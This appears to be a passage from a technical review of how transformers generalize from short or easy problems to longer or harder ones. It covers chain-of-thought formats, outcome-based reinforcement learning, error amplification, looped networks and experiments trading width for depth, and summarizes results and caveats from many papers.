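Kraus and colleagues get around both problems by changing what the model reads and writes. Each input token comes with a signpost, a token unique to its position, so the model can refer to a place in the input without ambiguity. When a value changes, the chain records both the old value and the new one. Suppose the records for one memory cell are 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1. The cell changed to 1 twice and away from 1 once, so it must now hold 1. The model can therefore find the current value by counting the records, whatever their order.

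With these two devices, the learner can simulate any Turing machine at any test length. For a machine with a given number of tapes, the chain's length is at most proportional to the running time plus the length of the input. The vocabulary must grow with the problem, because a longer tape needs more signposts. Training examples start at a random signpost, so the model is trained on all the signposts before it is given a long input. For a real model, whose context window is fixed, half as many signposts as the window has positions would be enough.

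In experiments, six-layer transformers were trained on inputs of up to 30 items and tested on inputs of up to 60. In the new format for parity, the network writes "even" and "odd" alternately, starting with "even", and stops when it has written one more word than there are ones in the string, rather than working through the string bit by bit. For 1101 it writes even, odd, even, odd, and the last word is the answer. Networks that learned this format still did well at twice the training length, while those that learned a conventional one failed. On S5, networks that used only signposts generalized to about 1.7 times the training length, and those that also recorded changes did better.

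Kraus and colleagues report the best three of seven runs, which they chose using validation data that included the longer inputs. The results therefore show that transfer from short inputs to longer ones is possible, but not how often it would happen if only short examples were available for choosing runs.

The formats also helped three open language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters without further training. The researchers used ordinary numbers as signposts in five worked examples. Accuracy on S5 and logical formulas generally rose, most of all on longer inputs.

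### Keeping attention on the right clauses

Gradient descent can find chains that transfer in at least one setting. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, study a one-layer transformer without position encodings on problems such as

x₁ = g₁(x₀), x₂ = g₂(x₁), x₃ = g₃(x₂), x₀ = 4.

Each g is an action that turns one state into another, and the model writes the values of x₁, x₂ and x₃ in turn. To find x₂, it needs the clause that contains g₂ and its own statement of x₁. The name x₁ appears in both, so attention can find them by matching names. The feed-forward stage learns the actions from one-step problems, and attention then uses two-step problems to learn how to find the clauses.

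How far training on short chains transfers to longer ones depends on the actions in the task. In one family of tasks, exactly one action leads from any state to any other, as with a six-position dial that can turn by zero to five places. After training on one and two steps, the network provably solves chains of up to about d^c steps, where d is the size of the vocabulary and c is a constant between 0 and 1. In the other family, the actions are all the rearrangements of a few objects, and the state is the position of one of them. With five objects, this is as hard as tracking all five, because running the task once for each object gives the whole arrangement. For this family, the proof guarantees only that a network that has mastered chains of one length can also solve chains twice as long. The theorem doesn't rule out transfer to even longer chains, although Huang and colleagues describe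 the result as a limit on transfer.

The proofs differ in how much attention strays from the two relevant clauses. If the stray share is ε in a chain of two steps, it is at most about

L / (L + 1/ε)

in a chain of L steps, leaving out constant factors. With ε at 0.01 percent, the bound is only 1.6 percent for 160 steps. With ε at 1 percent, it is 9 percent for 10 steps and 62 percent for 160. For the dial, ε shrinks as the vocabulary grows, while for rearrangements the proof shows only that it stays below a small constant.

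Huang and colleagues partly blame distractors, which are other clauses whose action happens to give the right next state. Attending to a distractor doesn't increase the loss in training, so training does little to discourage it. But this can't be the main explanation for their experimental results, because distractors were about equally common in both tasks. One in five rearrangements of five objects moves a given object to a given place, and one in six turns of the dial takes it from a given setting to another. The proof also suggests a different cause, which is that the weights learned for rearrangements depend more on the action than on the current state, making it harder to balance attention between the two clauses.

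If a network trained on chains of one length is guaranteed to solve chains twice as long, repeated training can extend its ability to much longer chains. The network labels the chains of twice the length and then trains on its own labels, without anyone supplying the answers. This sharpens its attention for the next doubling. After a number of rounds proportional to log d, it can solve the longest chains for which there are enough variable names.

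In the experiments, training began with chains of five steps. The network for the dial was then nearly perfect on chains of up to 160 steps. The network for S5 lost accuracy much sooner, but after three rounds of self-training, on chains of 10, 20 and 40 steps, it was also nearly perfect at 160.

Kraus and colleagues point out that these results are consistent with the TC0 barrier, because every step has its own variable name and the vocabulary has to grow with the longest chain. The network can use these names to find its way along the chain. Each variable receives only one value, so the network never has to find the latest of several. The proof also simplifies training a good deal, for example by holding most of the attention weights at zero.

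### Rewards for the final answer alone

Huang and colleagues first train their networks on worked examples that show every step. In reinforcement learning, a model may instead be rewarded only for its final answer and have to discover the steps itself. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* shows that success in this setting depends on including easy problems in the training data.

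The prompt lists the arrows of two separate chains of n vertices each, followed by a starting vertex. The model writes one vertex after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and it earns a reward if it finishes on the chain where it started. Problems are easy if the starting vertex is near the end of its chain. Before training, the model moves forward somewhat more often than backward, and it sometimes jumps to the other chain.

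Suppose a fixed share of the training problems start within a fixed distance of the end. Training then makes the forward step almost certain from every vertex, and the time needed to push the chance of a wrong step below ε grows at most as n²/ε². But if every training problem starts at least a fixed fraction of n away from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes even after a time exponential in n. (The positive theorem also requires that there be no problems of intermediate difficulty. This is probably an artefact of the proof, because training worked with such problems too.)

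Training on hard problems alone gives the model almost no signal. If the untrained model jumps on 10 percent of its steps, it completes about 73 percent of three-step walks without a jump, but only about one in 38,000 walks of 100 steps. After a jump it is equally likely to finish on either chain, so its reward on a long problem is close to a coin flip. A small improvement in its steps barely changes its average reward on long problems but raises it noticeably on short ones.

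In one experiment, the chains had 12 vertices and a one-layer network trained only on problems that needed at most four steps. It solved every test problem of up to eleven steps, always by the direct route. A network trained on problems of all distances scored 99.3 percent. The prompts were the same size in training and testing, so the network had to take more steps but not search a longer list. Every vertex also had its own name, which avoided the problem of repeated text.

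The researchers found a similar pattern in two language models with about 3 billion parameters. The prompt contained 15 shuffled equations whose variables were all 0 or 1, and the models had to give the value of a variable at the end of a chain of 14 dependencies. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Dependencies in the training problems | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 14 only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
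| 1 to 14 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 to 9 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Qwen scored 96.8 percent when trained on three levels of difficulty spread from fairly easy to hardest, but only 52.9 percent when the three levels were all close to the hardest, so greater variety doesn't explain the gain. Training on very easy problems alone did not transfer to the hardest ones. The small network succeeded after training only on short walks, but the language models needed problems of intermediate difficulty.

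### Errors that build up

If each step is 99.9 percent accurate and errors are independent, a chain of 1,000 steps is entirely correct only about 37 percent of the time. The theorem about rewards bounds the chance of an error at each step by ε, so completing n steps reliably requires ε to be well below 1/n. The bound on training time then grows as n⁴ instead of n².

The calculation for 1,000 steps assumes that late steps are as reliable as early ones, which is false if attention becomes more diluted as the text grows. Suppose the error rate at step t is t in a million. A chain of 1,000 steps then has about a 61 percent chance of containing no errors, but a chain of 4,000 has only a 0.03 percent chance. With a constant error rate that gave the same 61 percent at 1,000 steps, the chance at 4,000 would be about 14 percent.

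An error can also grow as it passes from step to step. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, bound this growth for steps that consist of vectors. Let J(k, t) be the largest factor by which a small change in step k can grow in its direct effect on step t. The total effect of an error at step i on step t is then at most about

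ρ(i, t) = J(i, t) + Σ J(k, t) ρ(i, k),

where the sum runs over all steps k between i and t. It adds up every route by which the error can travel.

If each step depends only on the one before, the factors multiply. Over 100 steps, a factor of 1.1 makes an error almost 14,000 times larger, while a factor of 0.9 nearly eliminates it. But factors below one do not always keep the error small, because a step may depend on many earlier ones. If every step depends on all the earlier ones with a factor of 0.1, the formula gives 0.1 × 1.1⁹⁹ after 100 steps, which is more than 1,000.

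Li, Duan and colleagues prove that one-layer transformers can learn to estimate the weights of a linear or quadratic function in steps that shrink errors. Each step corrects the previous estimate, so an early mistake fades. Mistakes persist in many other kinds of reasoning, such as composing permutations in S5, where one wrong result makes every later result wrong even if all later compositions are correct.

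The researchers also fine-tuned three language models of 1 to 2 billion parameters to carry out graph algorithms. The bound and the measured excess loss both rose steeply as the chains lengthened to six steps. The bound was about 8 times too large for one model and 100,000 to a million times too large for the other two, so it is useful at most for showing the trend. It also treats each written token as a smooth average over the vocabulary, but real tokens are discrete, so a small internal error disappears if it doesn't change which token the model writes.

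Their training method makes later steps less sensitive to earlier ones by shortening the chains and training with rounded weights. Accuracy rose by 3.5 percent on average across seven tasks, and by 8.2 percent on longer inputs.

### When more steps stop helping

Repeating a step that corrects an estimate can make the estimate worse if the model does it too many times. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) calculates when this happens for a simplified attention layer that estimates the hidden weights of a linear function from examples in its prompt. In training, the layer produces its estimate in one step. At test time, it repeatedly reads and refines its own estimate, so any chain of more than one step is longer than those in training.

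After t steps, the remaining error is

w − ŵₜ = (I − AS/α)ᵗ w,

where w is the vector of true weights, ŵₜ is the estimate, A is the correction the layer has learned, S is a matrix computed from the examples, and α is the number of examples per unknown weight. The same matrix multiplies the error at every step, so a flaw in A has the same effect again and again. How good A is depends on τ, the number of training tasks per unknown weight.

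| Training tasks | Examples in the prompt | Effect of more steps |
|---|---|---|
| τ above a critical value | More than one per unknown | Error falls exponentially towards zero |
| τ at the critical value | More than one per unknown | Error falls towards zero, but slowly |
| τ above the critical value | Fewer than one per unknown | Error levels off above zero |
| τ below the critical value | Any number | Error can fall at first, but eventually grows |

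The critical value depends on α and on the noise in the training data. Without noise, the formula gives 3.5 training tasks per unknown for a prompt with two examples per unknown, and about 1.6 for a prompt with four. If the prompt has only half as many examples as unknowns, half of the initial error remains even with unlimited training and unlimited steps, because the prompt lacks the information needed to remove it. Just below the critical value, the best number of steps is inversely proportional to the gap between τ and that value.

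Part of the derivation still lacks a rigorous proof, but its predictions agree closely with simulations. Small models with ordinary softmax attention showed the same broad patterns, although their error fell more slowly. Some networks that repeat their layers also get worse after too many repetitions. It is much less clear that the theory describes reasoning in words, where a model can do something different at each step and can check its work.

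### Long proofs of true-or-false statements

On some problems, models trained to write out their reasoning do worse than models trained to answer immediately. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) generated 23 million statements of propositional logic with formal proofs. They fine-tuned language models to classify each statement as true or false, either immediately or after writing a proof. They trained the models on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs.

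The researchers compared sets of problems by depth and breadth. Depth is the number of stages a proof goes through, including dead ends, and breadth is the number of different statements of a given size. The models that wrote proofs usually did better on two broad and fairly shallow sets, while the models that answered immediately did better on two narrow ones. The gap reached 50 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model on the deepest set, which contained variations on the principle that if there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share a hole.

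The models that wrote proofs generally misclassified fewer statements, but on deep problems they often failed to finish the proof and so gave no answer. These models were trained on fixed proofs, so the result may not apply to models that develop their own way of reasoning through reinforcement learning.

The result also does not mean that a single forward pass can do more serial computation than a written proof. Proofs of the pigeon statements can be exponentially long, but checking whether every pigeon can have a permitted hole to itself settles them much faster. The models that answered immediately may have learned part of such a shortcut, or only some regularity in how the statements were built.

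Tong and colleagues found the same trade-off in a one-layer transformer that had to decide whether one symbol leads to another along one of several separate rows. It was trained on pairs up to a certain distance apart and tested on pairs further apart. As the number of rows B grew, accuracy without written steps fell in proportion to 1/B², while accuracy with them stayed the same. Longer rows put written steps at a disadvantage. Doubling the row length required about twice the network width without written steps and about four times the width with them, because the steps listed the whole row and diluted the useful signal. But whenever one symbol did not lead to the other, the two came from different rows, so a network that answered without written steps only had to learn which symbols shared a row, not their order.

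## Training experiments with networks that repeat their layers

A network that repeats one block of layers can take more serial steps at test time without writing any tokens. If the block has learned a rule that works at every stage of a problem, repeating it more times should let the network solve problems harder than any in training. Researchers first tested this on small networks of the kind used for images, and later on transformers.

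### Running parities, mazes and chess puzzles

The early experiments used convolutional networks. A convolutional layer updates each position in a string or image from that position and its immediate neighbours, using the same rule everywhere. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues looped a block of four such layers and compared it with ordinary networks of the same depth, in which every layer had its own weights.

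In one task, the network reads a string of bits and outputs the running parity at every position. After training on 32-bit strings with 10 iterations, a looped network solved 31 percent of 40-bit strings with the same 10 iterations, and an ordinary network solved 25 percent. With more iterations, looped networks solved more than 90 percent. Ordinary networks with up to 528 layers solved at most 53 percent of 40-bit strings and 27 percent of 44-bit strings.

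The maze networks trained on 9×9 mazes. These sizes count the walls, so a 9×9 maze is a grid of five by five cells. A network trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the 13×13 mazes, and running it for five more iterations raised this to over 70 percent. In chess, the networks trained on 600,000 easy puzzles and had to find the best move in harder ones. Extra iterations helped only a little. Harder chess puzzles use the same size board, and Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that a puzzle's rating, which comes from human players, may be a poor guide to the computation it requires.

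More iterations are needed partly because convolution moves information only one position per layer. A shallow network therefore cannot connect the first bit of a long string to the last, whatever method it has learned. But this doesn't explain the whole gain. Ten iterations, plus a few layers before and after the loop, make 44 layers, which is enough to span a 40-bit string, and the 528-layer network had far more layers than that requires.

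### Overthinking

These networks could also lose a correct answer by running for too long, which Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) call overthinking in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*. On 48-bit strings, the older design's accuracy peaked at about 95 percent after 42 iterations and then fell. This design receives the problem only at the start, so errors build up in its internal state and it cannot check them against the original problem. It can also learn behaviour that is useful only at a particular iteration, such as the fifth.

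Bansal and colleagues made two changes. They fed the input back into the block at every iteration, and they added what they call progressive training. In this training, the network runs for a random number of iterations and is then trained to get from that partial result to the solution in a second random number of iterations, with the two numbers adding up to at most 30. The network therefore learns to correct imperfect states without relying on how many iterations have passed.

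This table gives the best average accuracy of networks that trained only on 32-bit strings or 9×9 mazes:

| Network | 512-bit strings | 59×59 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no loop | 0% | 0% |
| Looped | 0% | 0% |
| Looped, progressive training | 11% | 0% |
| Looped, input fed back | 96% | 83% |
| Looped, both changes | 97% | 97% |

The averages leave out runs that did not reach 99 percent accuracy on their training data. In chess, the two changes together raised accuracy from 79 to 83 percent on puzzles just above the training range, but accuracy on much harder puzzles seemed to have a ceiling.

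Feeding the input back mattered most, and another test suggests why. The researchers let a network work on one maze for 50 iterations, then replaced its internal state with the state from a different maze. Networks that kept receiving the input returned to the original maze and solved it at least 97 percent of the time, while the others never did.

The best networks also solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201×201, using 2,000 iterations, and one maze of size 801×801. The paper reports 20,000 iterations for the 801×801 maze in its main text but 10,000 in a caption. The stated depth of 100,004 layers fits 20,000, because feeding the input back adds a fifth layer to each iteration.

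The networks used far more serial steps than the tasks require. Although trained with only 30 iterations, they took about 240 to process a 512-bit string, whereas combining neighbours in pairs takes nine rounds. Convolutional networks can't use such a short method, because the first bit needs about 100 iterations to influence the last position.

### What the maze network learned

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested the trained maze network on changes other than size. With 3,000 iterations, it solved all 100 test mazes at every size they tried, up to 99×99. Every training maze started at a dead end, however, and when the start could have several open neighbours, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100 to 72 percent. Accuracy also dropped sharply when the mazes contained loops, and running the network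 for more than 30 iterations made no difference on those mazes.

The network's failures on mazes with loops suggest that it uses a method like dead-end filling, which repeatedly blocks off any square with only one open neighbour, apart from the start and the finish. In a maze without loops, this leaves only the route. A loop has no dead end, so it stays in the answer. Knutson and colleagues compared the network with this method on 143,000 mazes and found the same output, right or wrong, on 98.8 percent of them. The match is not complete, because a start with several open neighbours causes trouble for the network but not for dead-end filling.

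Dead-end filling suits a convolutional network well. Each decision depends only on a square and its neighbours, and a larger maze needs the same decision more times. Once no dead ends are left, further steps change nothing, which may be why extra iterations did no harm. The success on huge mazes is real easy-to-hard generalization, but much of what made it possible came from the architecture, which applies the same local rule at every square and does not depend on numbered positions.

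Training on the original mazes did not favor a method that also handles loops. Adding even a small share of mazes with loops to the training data greatly raised overall accuracy. However, the retrained networks were worse at generalizing from small mazes to large ones, and Knutson and colleagues could not identify the method these networks used.

Bansal and colleagues had suggested that their networks avoid overthinking by settling into a fixed state. Knutson and colleagues found that the maze network usually ended up alternating between two states instead. Both states gave the correct route, so a network can keep giving the same answer without settling into a fixed state.

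### Looped transformers within the training range

Attention can fetch information from any position in a single layer, so information in a transformer is not limited to moving one position per layer. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) compared looped transformers with ordinary ones that applied the same number of layers but had more weights. One layer repeated 12 times added 32 three-digit numbers with 99.6 percent accuracy. Twelve separate layers scored 100 percent, and a single layer used once scored zero.

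One layer repeated six times scored 99.5 percent on the task of following pointers through a string of letters for 32 hops, about the same as six separate layers. The hand-built solution described earlier needs seven layers for 32 hops, so the trained networks nearly always get the right answer with one layer fewer. Saunshi and colleagues also trained language models on 250 billion tokens. The looped models were worse at predicting text than ordinary models of equal depth, but came close to them on reasoning tests and sometimes beat them.

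These results show that many problems need depth more than a large number of weights. They don't show transfer to harder problems, because the training and test problems covered the same range of difficulty and the number of iterations stayed fixed.

Repeating layers can also make a solution easier to find. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, gave networks the arrows of a 16-node ring in random order and asked which node lies a given number of hops from a starting node. A block of four layers repeated eight times learned the task in all five training runs, while an ordinary 32-layer network failed in all five. But the ordinary network succeeded in four of five runs at a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments at each training step), so it was able to express a solution even though the first five runs didn't find one.

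The looped networks usually advanced about one hop per iteration, and networks with fewer iterations than hops learned to make several hops at a time. When the researchers copied in the internal state from a prompt with a different starting node, the network usually finished that prompt's walk, so it was using these intermediate results. When the ordinary network succeeded, it showed no trace of the intermediate nodes until its last few layers. On a ring of 32 nodes, even the looped network mostly failed. Of three runs, one learned the first six hops and the other two learned at most one. Training included every number of hops from 1 to 15, and nobody has tested whether these networks can make more hops if they run for more iterations than in training.

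### Adding iterations for longer chains

Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, trained looped transformers on easy problems and tested them on harder ones. The main task was connectivity in graphs whose edges are arrows. The network trained on paths of one to five arrows, using five to eight iterations.

The network solved every path of up to eight arrows when it ran at least as many iterations as there were arrows. With one iteration fewer than the number of arrows, it did no better than chance. At ten arrows it did no better than chance even with 20 iterations, so the failure had some cause other than a lack of steps. Doubling the network's width raised accuracy at ten arrows to 84 percent on average, but no network solved paths of twelve arrows.

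A fixed-depth transformer with several times as many parameters scored 77 percent at six arrows and scored at chance from eight onward, so it extrapolated by only one arrow, and imperfectly. The comparison depends on how many layers the fixed network had. If each of its layers was the size of the looped one, its 0.8 million parameters would make about six layers.

An adjacency mask helped the looped network a great deal by letting each point attend only to itself and to points it shares an arrow with. Because the mask supplies the connections, the network doesn't have to work them out from a list of arrows and only has to pass a mark along them, one arrow per iteration, much as the maze network worked through neighbouring squares. If the fixed-depth network used the same mask and had six layers, it could not have carried information across eight arrows, whatever its weights. Its failure would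 then confirm that depth must grow with the path's length, but it would be no evidence about what easy training data can teach a network that is deep enough.

Chen's other two tasks had no mask, and the looped network lost its advantage on them. On nested logical formulas deeper than any in training, it scored 95 percent, while a fixed-depth network with about six times as many parameters scored 97. On family relations described in shuffled sentences, the looped network averaged only about 60 percent on longer chains, where guessing gives 50, and the fixed-depth network scored within two points of it. More iterations improved the looped network's scores on both tasks, up to a plateau. But the results give no reason to think that looping transfers better to harder problems than ordinary depth does when the fixed-depth network already has enough layers.

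*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) reports clear transfer even without a mask or convolutions. The networks memorised 2,000 facts linking 200 entities, then answered questions that named one entity and a list of relations to follow from it. Nothing in the architecture marked which entities were connected. Training began with questions with two relations and added longer ones only once the network had mastered the shorter ones. One network needed over 1.3 million training steps to master four relations, but then reached 19 with very little further training.

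To compare networks fairly, the researchers also trained several on questions of up to 12 relations. These networks failed on longer questions when run for the same number of iterations as in training. With more iterations, a network trained with six iterations could answer questions of up to 14 relations, and one trained with eight could answer questions of up to 19. Networks trained with four or fewer iterations did not improve when run longer.

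This is some of the best evidence that looped transformers can learn a step from short chains and reuse it on longer ones. The increase in length is modest, though, at a factor of about 1.6 (from 12 relations to 19). Chen's increase from five arrows to eight is about the same, while the convolutional networks went from 32 bits to 512, a factor of 16.

Overthinking accounts for part of this limit. The margin by which each network scored the correct answer above the closest wrong one rose to a peak and then shrank with more iterations, and the peak was lower for longer questions. A network trained with varying numbers of iterations gained nothing from running for more than about 15. Kohli and colleagues tried feeding the input back in at every iteration, which had solved the problem for mazes, but it did not solve it here.

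Looping also helped with a different kind of transfer: combining facts that had appeared in training only on their own, never as part of a two-step question. Looped networks learned to do this, and an ordinary eight-layer network never did. An ordinary network may store a fact in its early layers, where it is no use for the second step, while a looped network has the same weights available at every step.

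### Deciding when to stop

If the right number of iterations depends on the difficulty of the problem, a person or a stopping rule has to set it. Chen tested a looped transformer that learns when to stop. On paths of 8 to 12 arrows, it used only about 4.5 iterations at the two endpoints and did no better than chance, so the learned stopping rule had failed to transfer. Kohli and colleagues had more success with a fixed rule that stops the network when its answer has nearly stopped changing and its confidence is high. Using only the first condition often stopped the network too early.

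In Chen's graph task, training a network to be right after every iteration hurt its performance. Networks trained this way scored 65 to 69 percent on twelve-arrow paths after one iteration, when the mask had kept nearly all the relevant information from reaching the endpoints. They had probably learned to guess from clues such as how many arrows the graph contains. Even when the early answers counted for only a tenth of the training loss, accuracy on ten-arrow paths fell to chance.

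### A language model that repeats its layers

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, used the same idea in a language model with 3.5 billion parameters. This is a form of latent reasoning, in which intermediate results stay in the model's internal states instead of being written out as tokens. The model has two layers at the start, a repeated block of four, and two at the end, which makes 132 layers when the block runs 32 times. As in the maze networks, the block receives the input again at every iteration, and training used a random number of iterations, 32 on average.

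Getting a large model to use its loop was difficult. In one failed run, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous iteration, so it predicted text no better with 32 iterations than with one. The final model was trained on about 800 billion tokens. On a test of grade-school word problems, it solved none with one iteration and 42 percent with 32. It also wrote out its reasoning on this test, which added serial steps beyond those in the loop.

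The number of useful iterations depended on the task and the prompt. On a set of difficult science questions, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 iterations when the prompt contained no worked examples, and after about 32 when it contained 25 to 50 examples. Geiping and colleagues suggest that the model uses the extra iterations to extract information from the examples.

They also trained a version that passes through the block only once. After training on 180 billion tokens, the single-pass version solved 2 percent of the word problems and the looped version solved 10 percent. The looped version did many times more computation per token, so this comparison can't separate the benefit of serial steps from the benefit of more computation in general.

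The model's improvement between 1 and 32 iterations is not easy-to-hard generalization, because its training data was not limited to easy problems and it averaged 32 iterations during training. It is also unclear whether each iteration carries out a recognisable step. Sesodia and colleagues report that Wenquan Lu and colleagues looked for a chain of such steps in this model and found little evidence of one. They suggest that the method of reading the internal states may have missed it, or that ordinary text, unlike a ring of nodes, does not train a model to take one clear step per iteration.

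## Training experiments on depth, width and new combinations

Adding layers to an ordinary transformer usually also adds weights, and larger networks tend to do better at almost everything. To isolate the effect of depth, researchers make each layer smaller as they add more layers, so the total number of weights stays about the same. On some problems, deep, narrow networks clearly beat shallow, wide ones. However, most of the gain comes from the first few added layers. Some of the best-known benchmarks are also poor tests of serial depth.

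### New combinations of familiar parts

Compositional generalization is success on new combinations of parts that are familiar from other contexts. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, test it by having networks translate English sentences into logical formulas. "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes

`*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4)`

where the numbers are word positions, counted from zero. In the training data, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject. The test includes sentences such as "The baby liked the hedgehog", where it is the object.

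Of the 21 types of test sentence, 18 are lexical like this one, with a familiar word in a new place in a familiar structure. The other three are structural. One attaches a phrase such as "on the table" to the subject, while in the training sentences such phrases attach only to objects. The remaining two nest phrases 3 to 12 levels deep, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced", while the training sentences have at most two levels.

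Kim and Linzen trained transformers and recurrent networks, which scored 96 to 99 percent on new sentences of the familiar kinds but only 16 to 35 percent on the new combinations. They got almost none of the sentences with deeper nesting right, and a transformer with five times as many weights did no better.

Only the nesting cases resemble a move from easy problems to hard ones. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) compares the lexical cases to filling in fixed templates, which takes no more serial steps than the training sentences. Even the nesting cases are a doubtful test of depth, because the network writes its formula token by token and can handle the clauses one at a time. About 90 percent of the errors on these cases came from ending the formula too early. *ReCOGS* (2023) also finds that incidental details of the output format greatly affect scores.

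### Trading feed-forward width for layers

In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) compared language models of different depths at each of three sizes, 41, 134 and 374 million weights. Within each size, they shrank the feed-forward stage to make room for more layers and left the token vectors and each layer's attention unchanged. At the largest size, the feed-forward stage had about 99,000 hidden units in the one-layer model and 1,770 per layer in the 32-layer model. They trained each model on about 131 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned it on COGS, a version of COGS with simpler formulas, and two other tasks.

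These are the results for the largest models. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Layers | COGS | COGS, simpler formulas | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.5% | 36.8% | 28.4 |
| 2 | 66.2% | 82.2% | 18.6 |
| 6 | 75.1% | 83.1% | 15.2 |
| 16 | 76.3% | 85.1% | 14.5 |
| 24 | 78.0% | 83.1% | 14.4 |
| 32 | 78.8% | 79.7% | 14.7 |

The second layer added 45 percentage points on COGS, while going from 6 layers to 32 added fewer than four. Scores leveled off because depth helped almost entirely with the lexical cases, and even the deepest models failed on the structural ones. The 18 lexical types make up 85.7 percent of the test, so a model that solved only those would get that score. The best score on the simpler formulas, at any size or depth, was 85.1 percent. The experiment therefore shows that a few layers help a model use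 familiar words in new places, but it provides no evidence that more layers help with deeper nesting.

Deeper models also predict text better, which alone might explain their higher scores. To test this, Petty and colleagues fine-tuned each deeper model from the point in pretraining when its perplexity only matched a shallower model's. The deeper models still generalized better, up to about six layers. This check used one run per model, and scores on some tasks vary widely. At the largest size, accuracy at turning active sentences into passive ones was 90 percent with four layers, 19 percent with six and 84 percent with eight.

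Each layer has the same attention setup, so deeper models also have more attention heads in total. The one-layer model has 64 and the 32-layer model has 2,048, so some of the benefit of depth may come from having more heads rather than from using them in sequence.

### School mathematics

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that depth had a much larger effect on harder problems. They generated word problems that define quantities in terms of one another, in shuffled order, where the task is to calculate one of them. The networks wrote out their solutions, and the training solutions contained only the calculations needed for the answer. Training problems took up to 21 operations and test problems up to 32.

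The networks had between 4 and 20 layers, with narrower vectors in the deeper ones. The networks in this table are all about the same size:

| Layers | Numbers per vector | Accuracy at 21 operations | Accuracy at 32 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,920 | 71.7% | 27.3% |
| 8 | 1,344 | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| 12 | 1,088 | 99.8% | 88.0% |
| 16 | 960 | 99.7% | 89.5% |
| 20 | 832 | 99.8% | 90.9% |

A 20-layer network with about half as many weights still scored 87.4 percent at 32 operations, so depth mattered far more than size. But the four-layer network already did poorly at 21 operations, which its training data included, so poor transfer was not its only problem. Adding layers beyond eight again brought only modest gains.

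Depth matters even when the network writes out its steps. Each calculation is easy, but before writing one, the network has to determine whether the answer depends on it, which can require tracing a chain of dependencies back from the question. Ye and colleagues looked for this planning with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal state. In a 20-layer network, probes on shallow layers could identify whether a quantity was necessary if it was close to the question in the chain. For quantities up to eight steps away, the probes became accurate only in deeper layers.

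Ye and colleagues add that a network would need less depth if it also wrote out this backward search, and that planning t steps ahead need not take t layers. More generally, it is hard to tell from probes how much depth a computation requires. According to *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026), transformers tend to spread the same computation over however many layers they have, although performance suffers below some minimum depth. A result that appears at layer 16 of a 20-layer network might therefore appear at layer 6 of an 8-layer one.

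### Questions with several hops

Networks that have to answer immediately need more layers for longer chains of facts. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* tests this with invented facts about 250 people and questions such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?" The test questions combined the facts in new ways but had the same number of hops as the training questions.

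| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

This is roughly one more layer per hop, but the width stayed fixed, so the deeper networks also had more weights. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) reports a similar drop for a two-layer network, from 100 percent on one reasoning step to 8.4 percent on two.

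With too little data, however, a 12-layer network failed just as badly. Trained on 4,000 questions, which were enough for two hops, it scored 6 percent on three hops and 4 percent on four. It needed five times as many for three hops and 20 times as many for four. Larger networks, with up to 770 million weights, needed about the same amounts. With 500 people and twice as many relations, four hops required 100 times as much data as two. Starting with easier questions and adding harder ones in stages reduced that to five times as much.

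The researchers think the cause is the number of possible combinations of relations. When they allowed only one relation in the first hop and one in the second, the original amount of data was enough for four hops. This suggests they are right, but the restriction also lets a network learn the first two hops as a single lookup, which shortens the chain.

The same paper proves that, if attention does not depend on the person in the question, k hops need at least k/(8pdH) layers, where p is the number of bits per number, d the vector size and H the number of heads. For a network with 12 heads, vectors of 768 numbers and 16 bits per number, 8pdH is about 1.2 million. The theorem covers only chains with fewer hops than there are people, so with 250 people it does not rule out a one-layer network. The pattern in the table shows what the networks learned in training, which may or may not reflect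 a limit on what they could express.

### Tracking rearrangements

Extra layers can also go largely unused. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained transformers on lists of 100 rearrangements. On S5, the four-layer networks tracked the exact arrangement only over a short initial stretch. After that, they generally identified whether the number of swaps so far was even or odd, but did no better than chance at choosing among the 60 arrangements that remained. Among networks of two to six layers with equal numbers of weights, greater depth lengthened the initial stretch only modestly. Networks of 4, 8 and 12 layers, trained with 36 random seeds, never learned the pairing method.

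With three objects, the networks again learned whether the number of swaps was even or odd. That left three possible arrangements, so they were right about a third of the time. Threshold circuits can solve the three-object problem in constant depth, so this pattern does not by itself indicate a depth limit. With four objects, for which constant depth is also enough, the networks tracked only nine steps exactly after five million training updates.

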